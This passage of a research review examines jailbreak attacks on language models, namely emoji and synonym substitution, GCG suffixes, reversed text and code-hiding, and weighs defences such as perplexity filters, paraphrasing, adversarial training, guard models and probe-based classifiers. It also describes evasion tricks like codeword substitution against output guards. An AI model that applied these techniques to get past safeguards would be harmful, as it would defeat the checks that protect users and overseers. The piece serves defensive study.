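*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) gives better evidence for the effect of replacement, though it used synonyms instead of emojis. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested eight open models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family. They took harmless requests that the models wrongly refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most two points.

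The emoji experiments lack a control like that second replacement, which shows that the effect depends on which word changes and that editing the sentence isn't enough. In a further test, choosing synonyms by how strongly each word affected refusal also made the models answer harmful requests more often. If a synonym can do this, an emoji with the same meaning plausibly can too.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, adding an unrelated harmful word to the end of requests that the models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. Qwen3.5-4B often refused even when it could correctly name the stray word in a separate chat. GPT-4o, conversely, can recognise a harmful emoji and still comply. Whether a model refuses therefore depends partly on the words themselves and not only on what the request means.

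The same study gives some support to the idea that decoration can work by changing the tone. Adding a style word, such as "whimsical", to harmful requests lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusals by about 19 points compared with adding a neutral word. But words the researchers had picked because they sounded reassuring, such as educational or professional terms, did not lower refusals. People may therefore guess wrong about which decorations will make a model less likely to refuse.

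### How a tokenizer splits an emoji

Cui and colleagues attribute the effect to tokenization. They ran 1,393 emojis through the tokenizers of several models, and the GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B tokenizers split more than 97% of the emojis into several tokens.

A computer stores most emojis as four bytes. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from sequences that occur often in its training text, so a common word gets its own token, while most emojis are split into several. Llama 3, for instance, splits the microbe emoji 🦠 into three tokens, each standing for one or two bytes and unreadable by itself. It splits the word "microbe" into "micro" and "be". The emoji and the word share no tokens, so the model must have learned separately that they mean the same thing.

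Splitting can't be the whole explanation, because tokenizers also split many ordinary words, such as "microbe". It also doesn't stop a model from understanding emojis, as GPT-4o's recognition rate of 87% shows. Nor does it explain why some models are more vulnerable. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B split about the same share of emojis, but the attack succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-4o.

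The lack of shared tokens probably matters more than the number of pieces. Zhang and colleagues predicted a word's effect on refusal fairly well from its embedding alone, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 71,583 words. An emoji has different embeddings from the word it replaces, so it may not affect refusal in the same way, even if the model later works out that the two mean the same. This would be a case of mismatched generalization, where pretraining teaches the model what emojis mean but safety training covers mostly words. Zhang and colleagues did not test emojis, so applying their result to emojis is a guess.

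### Emojis in toxic web text

Another proposal is that models learned from web text to tolerate harmful uses of emojis. Cui and colleagues took the 61 emojis that appeared more than 20 times in their prompts and looked for them in about 100,000 documents from C4, a public collection of web text. They found 398 documents with at least one of these emojis and used GPT-4o to classify each document as toxic or not. Of the 61 emojis, 32.8% appeared in toxic contexts, such as advertisements for gambling, illegal downloads and pornography.

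This is weak evidence. If each document contained only one of the emojis, there would be an average of 6.5 documents per emoji, and a single toxic document would give a typical emoji a toxicity rate of 15%. Cui and colleagues did not check how often the corresponding words appear in toxic text, and words for crimes probably appear there often. They call the link a potential correlation. It could even work in the opposite direction, because a model trained on many fraudulent advertisements containing an emoji should be better at recognising a fraudulent request that uses it. A proper test would be to train two models on the same text, with the toxic documents removed for one of them.

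### The 50-prompt test and its statistics

A much smaller study, Gopinadh and Hussain's *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2026), found far lower success rates. They sent 50 emoji prompts to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sorted the answers by keyword and checked the results by hand. Answers labelled "partial" were ambiguous, and many treated the prompt as harmless. The success rates were 10% on Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, 6% on Llama 3 8B and zero on Qwen 2 7B.

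Gopinadh and Hussain report that the models differed significantly, with a chi-square statistic of 32.94 and a *p*-value below 0.001. Their own counts don't support this. A chi-square test compares each observed count *O* with the count *E* that one would expect if all the models behaved alike:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

There were 13 successes across the four models, for example, so the expected number for each model is 13/4 = 3.25. The last column of the table gives the sum of the four terms in each row.

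| Outcome | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Expected for each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3.25 | 5.15 |
| Partial | 15 | 15 | 18 | 25 | 18.25 | 3.66 |
| Failed | 30 | 30 | 29 | 25 | 28.50 | 0.60 |

The total is 9.41. With four models and three outcomes, the test has (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.15. If the four models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time. The usual threshold for significance is 5%, so the counts are not good evidence that the models differ. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (Gopinadh, 2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, repeats the figure of 32.94.

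The chi-square test is only approximate when expected counts are below five, as they are for the successes. But an exact test comparing the highest and lowest results, five successes out of 50 and none out of 50, gives a *p*-value of 0.056, which is also above the threshold.

Fifty prompts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

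$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For five successes out of 50, the interval runs from 4.3% to 21.4%. For Qwen 2 7B, which had zero successes, it runs up to 7.1%, so the "complete resistance" that Gopinadh and Hussain describe could be a chance result with a true success rate of one in 20.

The compliance figures contain another error. Gopinadh and Hussain define an answer as compliant with ethical guidelines unless the jailbreak succeeded, so Gemma 2 9B, with five successful jailbreaks, should score 90%. They report 66% and describe the model as unusually permissive, but they report 88% for Mistral 7B, which had the same counts.

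The study also has no plain-text control, so it can't show whether emojis made these models more or less likely to give harmful answers. Mistral 7B answered 91% of the undisguised harmful requests in Maddula's study, so a 10% success rate on emoji prompts could mean that the emojis mostly confused it.

Both main emoji studies tested Llama 3 8B. Cui and colleagues reported a success rate of 28.46%, while Gopinadh and Hussain reported 6%, or three successes in 50 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the lower rate is 2.1% to 16.2%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance and probably reflects the prompts. Gopinadh and Hussain's examples are very short questions in which emojis replace most of the important words, leaving a model little context for interpreting them. Cui and colleagues kept more of the sentence in words and had people check that the meaning survived. The two studies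 also used different requests and judges.

### Newer models

There are few results for recent models. Maddula also tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which gave harmful answers to three of the 300 plain requests and to none of those decorated with emojis. This is reassuring only about decoration, because the emojis didn't replace any words. The synonym experiments covered newer open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and show that whether a model refuses can still depend on a single word.

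The evidence for the strongest commercial models is indirect. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested six fixed disguises and framings, none of them emojis, and they almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. A model that resists ciphers could still comply because of the rewording, which explained half of the increase in Cui and colleagues' test. Persuasive rewording without emojis sometimes worked on Fable 5.1, so a test of emojis on such a model would again need a comparison version with the emojis turned back into words.

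## Defences against the three techniques

Most GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so even a simple filter can catch them. Reversed text looks odd too, but a sentence with a couple of emojis looks like an ordinary message. A defence that stops one technique may therefore do little against another. Developers can change or block the prompt before the model reads it, retrain the model, or have a second model check the request and the answer.

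### Perplexity filters

In 2023 Jain and colleagues tried several simple defences against GCG. One was a filter that blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain request in AdvBench. On five open models, at most 1% of prompts with a GCG suffix got past this filter.

Perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so a short suffix is harder to detect in a long prompt. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have an average negative log probability of 3, and 20 suffix tokens average 9. The whole prompt averages 4.2, which gives a perplexity of 67, compared with 20 for the ordinary part alone. Ten suffix tokens by themselves have a perplexity of about 8,100. A second version of the filter checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens and caught every suffix.

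Jain and colleagues then let the attacker adapt, by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}$$

With α at 0.1, nearly all 20-token suffixes passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and 32% jailbroke the model. Of the ten-token suffixes, 32% passed the windowed filter and 52% jailbroke the model. The filter made the attack harder in 2023, but later methods such as GASP produce readable suffixes, which should pass more easily.

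Reversed text also has high perplexity, so a filter could flag it. Emoji prompts that keep most of the sentence in ordinary words probably raise perplexity much less.

The main cost is in blocked customers. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 8.9%.

### How false alarms add up

Attacks are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms matters. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches every attack but also flags 1% of ordinary prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts it flags one attack and about 100 harmless ones. The share of flagged prompts that are attacks is

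$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

where π is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* is the share of attacks the filter catches and *f* is the share of ordinary prompts it flags. Here the result is about 1%. Better detection can't improve it, because *d* is already 1, so the developer has to lower *f*. With the windowed perplexity filter, there would be almost 890 false alarms for each attack.

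Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them. If a second check also flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, the 100 false alarms would fall to one. In practice, the second check is more likely to flag a prompt that the first has already flagged.

### Rewriting the prompt

A GCG suffix depends on its exact tokens, so rewording the prompt should destroy it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

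| Model | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing the prompt removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It couldn't protect Alpaca much, because Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests without any attack. Answers to ordinary instructions got worse by roughly 10% to 15%, partly, it seems, because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. The defence also needs an extra model call for every prompt.

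Paraphrasing works less well when the attack doesn't depend on exact wording. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) used Mistral 7B to paraphrase 300 HarmBench prompts. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, a drop that could easily be chance.

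A paraphraser would probably turn emojis back into words. Cui and colleagues' control prompts suggest that this would help a lot on GPT-4o but much less on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the paraphraser can decode reversed text, the target model receives the request in plain English and has a chance to refuse. Otherwise, the target receives nonsense, which is safe but also ruins the prompt of someone who wants help with a word puzzle.

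Jain and colleagues also tried a milder change that keeps the text but randomly splits its tokens into smaller ones. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. But on Vicuna, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%. The researchers conclude that models refuse less reliably when a request is split in an unusual way. Reversed letters and emojis also change how a request is split.

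### Decoding before screening

Normalization converts different versions of a text into one standard form, for example by removing capitals and extra spaces. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues used it to try to reduce 100 random variations of each request, with scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters, to a single form. All 100 remained different. Normalization turns "BrAed" into "braed" but doesn't correct it to "bread".

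A program could screen each prompt as written and again after undoing each of the three kinds of reversal that FlipAttack uses. This would take little computation, but attackers can disguise prompts in many other ways. Huang's 20 transformations alone can be chained three at a time in 8,000 ways.

A more general method is to have a model decode the prompt and then screen the result. Bin Safi in effect tested this by sending models their own decoded text as a new request, which usually led to more refusals. A capable decoder should handle FlipAttack fairly easily, since the prompt has to include instructions for restoring the text.

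### Adversarial training

Developers can also train the model on attacks. In each round of adversarial training, they search for the change to the input that does the most damage and then adjust the model so that it gives the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *B(x)* is the set of allowed changes to the input *x*, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer *y*. For a harmful request, *y* is a refusal.

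The search inside the brackets is the slow part, since a GCG run can take hours, so Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts written by people instead. This made almost no difference, and GCG still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. When they also trained the model away from specific harmful answers, it began repeating the same word. Training on GCG itself works better, as *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reported, and takes only a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

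Latent adversarial training saves time by changing hidden states directly instead of searching for tokens. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that finding the harmful changes still takes about two thirds of the computation. They searched for these changes on a smaller copy of the model and trained only 0.0118% of the parameters, which cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. Their models were classifiers, so the result applies more directly to guard models than to chatbots.

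Consistent with what is known about suffixes, protecting only the last token's hidden state was not enough, because attention carried the effect of earlier suffix tokens past it. Protecting a window of final tokens worked much better.

Adversarial training prepares a model only for changes to a prompt like those it was trained on. There is no obvious reason why training on suffixes would help with reversed sentences, and a model trained on reversed sentences might still answer a harmful request written in some other code.

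### Training on internal activations

Damping attention to the suffix weakens GCG by changing what happens at the template tokens while the model runs. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, change the same place through training. They pair a plain harmful request with a reworded version that gets past the model's refusals, and minimize

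$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\left\lVert h_{\ell,t}(\text{reworded})-h^{\text{old}}_{\ell,t}(\text{plain})\right\rVert^2$$

The sums run over all layers ℓ and over the last few tokens *t* that the two prompts share, usually about six template tokens. The second term comes from the model before training. If that model refuses a plain request for a bread recipe, the trained model should have the same hidden states after a cleverly reworded request as the original model had after the plain one, and so refuse it too.

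Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models on about 100 such pairs each. Fixed jailbreaks then succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the models. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each target. These attackers succeeded nearly every time on the undefended models and almost never on three of the defended ones. The defended models could refuse even when the researchers replaced their reasoning with reasoning that agreed to help.

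Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by a few points. MMLU can't show whether the models became too cautious, because it contains no harmless requests that sound harmful. The jailbreaks in these experiments reworded requests in ordinary language. Emoji prompts are also partly reworded, and GCG acts through the template tokens, so there is some reason to expect the training to help with both. Reversed text changes the request more, so the hidden states may be harder to match.

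### Checking the request and the answer

A guard model that screens prompts has to understand them. WildGuard, for example, missed almost all the letter-reversed requests that Reza and colleagues tried. Companies want guards to be cheap, so a guard is often smaller than the model it protects, and the larger model may decode a request that the guard can't.

Screening only the prompt can miss many harmful requests, even when they are written in plain language. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a system that applied its defences only when a classifier flagged the prompt as risky. The classifier failed to flag 116 of 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

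A guard that checks the answer does not need to decode the request. FlipAttack reverses the request but normally gets its answer in ordinary English, because an encoded answer would be less useful to the attacker. If the answer to "daerb rof epicer a em eviG" begins with 500 grams of flour, the guard can recognise a bread recipe without reading the request. The same check works for GCG and emoji prompts. An attacker can respond by asking for a disguised answer, as Huang did, or one with emojis inserted.

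Some disguised answers make sense only alongside the request. For example, a prompt might tell the model to call flour "sand" and the oven "the cave", so that the answer explains how to wet some sand and leave it in a cave. A guard can work out what this means if it also reads the prompt, but the answer alone contains nothing to flag. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers had used substitutions like this against Anthropic's earlier guards, and replaced those guards with a classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer.

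Disguises can also make the answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's accuracy.

### The best attack depends on the defence

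In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the defence can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. One attack sends 100 randomly scrambled versions of a request. The other hides the request in computer code and sends the same prompt 100 times. They tested both against SAGE, which has the target model assess the request and answer it in a single response, and against Llama Guard 3, which screens the prompt separately. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at least once. The last row shows a variation of the second attack, in which the researchers reworded the request each time before putting it in code.

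| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text, 100 versions | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Code, same prompt each time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code, request reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE stopped nearly all the scrambled requests but failed on two thirds of those in code. With Llama Guard, the scrambled requests did better, but only three more of them got a harmful answer. The guard itself let through at least one version of 53 scrambled requests and 14 in code, but many of the scrambled ones then failed to get a harmful answer. WildGuard, combined with normalization, let through 93 scrambled requests and 60 in code. Scrambled requests got more harmful answers than requests in code in four of the six combinations of guard and target model.

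Llama Guard reads only the prompt and always gives the same prompt the same verdict, so resending it gains nothing at that stage, though a new version gets a new verdict. SAGE's assessment comes from the target model, which often treated it as part of the task and went on to answer. The assessment can also vary between tries. With the model's randomness turned off, a later version of the code attack succeeded on 16 requests under SAGE, down from 59. Without a defence, the number fell only from 96 to 83. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check with no randomness, but they didn't measure how many harmless requests it would block. Many of the successful attacks also produced vague answers, and only 24 of the 67 requests that got past SAGE in code led to usable detail.

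FlipAttack, like the code attack, sends one fixed prompt, so it would have only one chance to get past a separate guard. That may be enough if the guard can't read reversed text. An attacker with a suffix generator such as *SALSA* can send a hundred different prompts, so they would gain more from trying again.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Researchers often test a defence with attack strings built for the undefended model. Almost any change to the prompt or the model may break these strings, so a low success rate may only mean that the attacker needs to run the search again. Jain and colleagues showed how a new search could work against paraphrasing. They used GCG to find a prompt that made the paraphraser, Llama-2-7B-Chat, reproduce a chosen string of ten adversarial tokens exactly.

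Bayoumi and colleagues tested defences that need no training, both on fixed prompts and against an attacking language model that could revise its prompt up to ten times. A self-reminder adds a note to the prompt telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting marks the user's message as data that the model shouldn't obey. Their layered defence combines the two and then has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of 250 safe prompts that each model refused.

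| Model and defence | Fixed prompts | Up to ten tries | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reminder | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spotlighting | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
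| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

For Llama, the first column shows no real difference between spotlighting and the self-reminder, but with ten tries, spotlighting fails almost twice as often.

Most of the increase comes from repeated attempts. In a smaller test of the layered defence on Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 48 of 100 requests when it could read the replies and 41 when it could not. Making refusals less informative would therefore help little.

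Rereading the answer, which takes one short extra call to the model, worked better than adding a second instruction to the prompt. On the fixed prompts, it cut the attack success rate on Qwen from 18.3% to 9.7%. It also caused only 16 of the 49 mistaken refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than the high rates in these tests suggest, because the safe prompts came from XSTest and were written to resemble harmful ones.

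In October 2025, a group including Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini reported that adaptive attacks had defeated twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guard models trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what is allowed. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers, but Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it refused too many harmless requests and required too much computation. The improved first generation cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

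The 2026 version begins with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the hidden states of the model it protects:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b)$$

The probe multiplies the hidden states $h_t$ at token *t* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to turn the result into a probability of harm. It adds almost no computation because the protected model has already computed the hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single unusual token doesn't trigger it.

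If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger guard scores the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the guard tend to make different mistakes, so the combined score is more accurate than either alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Compute figures are relative to the first system.

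| System | Computing cost (%) | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | User requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| One guard that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The compute saving is large and well supported. If the old guards added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and the new ones add only 3.5% as much, the new ones add about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

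There is less evidence on robustness because high-risk jailbreaks are so rare. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the last system. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

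Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. In the earlier example with one attack in 10,000 prompts, a rate of 0.05% would mean five false alarms per attack. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic, or 550 prompts in 10,000, to the larger guard, but hardly any of the people who sent them would notice.

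The probe may be especially useful against reversed text. The model has to work out what such a request means to answer it, and Chua and colleagues found that a harmfulness signal can reappear in the hidden states while a model writes its answer. A probe could detect that signal even if an outside guard couldn't decode the prompt. But the published results don't separate reversal, emojis or suffixes from other attacks, and these classifiers cover only a few kinds of weapon, so a request about fraud, for example, would be left to the model's other safeguards.

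### Safeguards on other 2026 models

Claude Fable 5 also has classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic has published a list of what they should and shouldn't block. A flagged request can go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless request is flagged can still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions never trigger this fallback, but describes the filters as quite sensitive.

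Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, and that it has no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. It deliberately kept a wide safety margin, so the classifiers still block some harmless work. Training can involve the same trade-off. In cybersecurity-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

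OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers around the model and later analysis of how people use it. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's hidden states for signs of cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more work into the model's own training, and it describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI builds some of the tests in its system cards from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in normal use.

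Google (2026) also uses filters outside the model and extra instructions that apply under certain conditions. Developers who build on its models can buy Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers, though Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists cost and delay as drawbacks. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reported better content safety than Gemini 3.5 Flash, with few unjustified refusals. Those scores come from automated tests and give only the change from the previous model, so they don't measure how often a jailbreak such as FlipAttack, which worked on most requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, would succeed.
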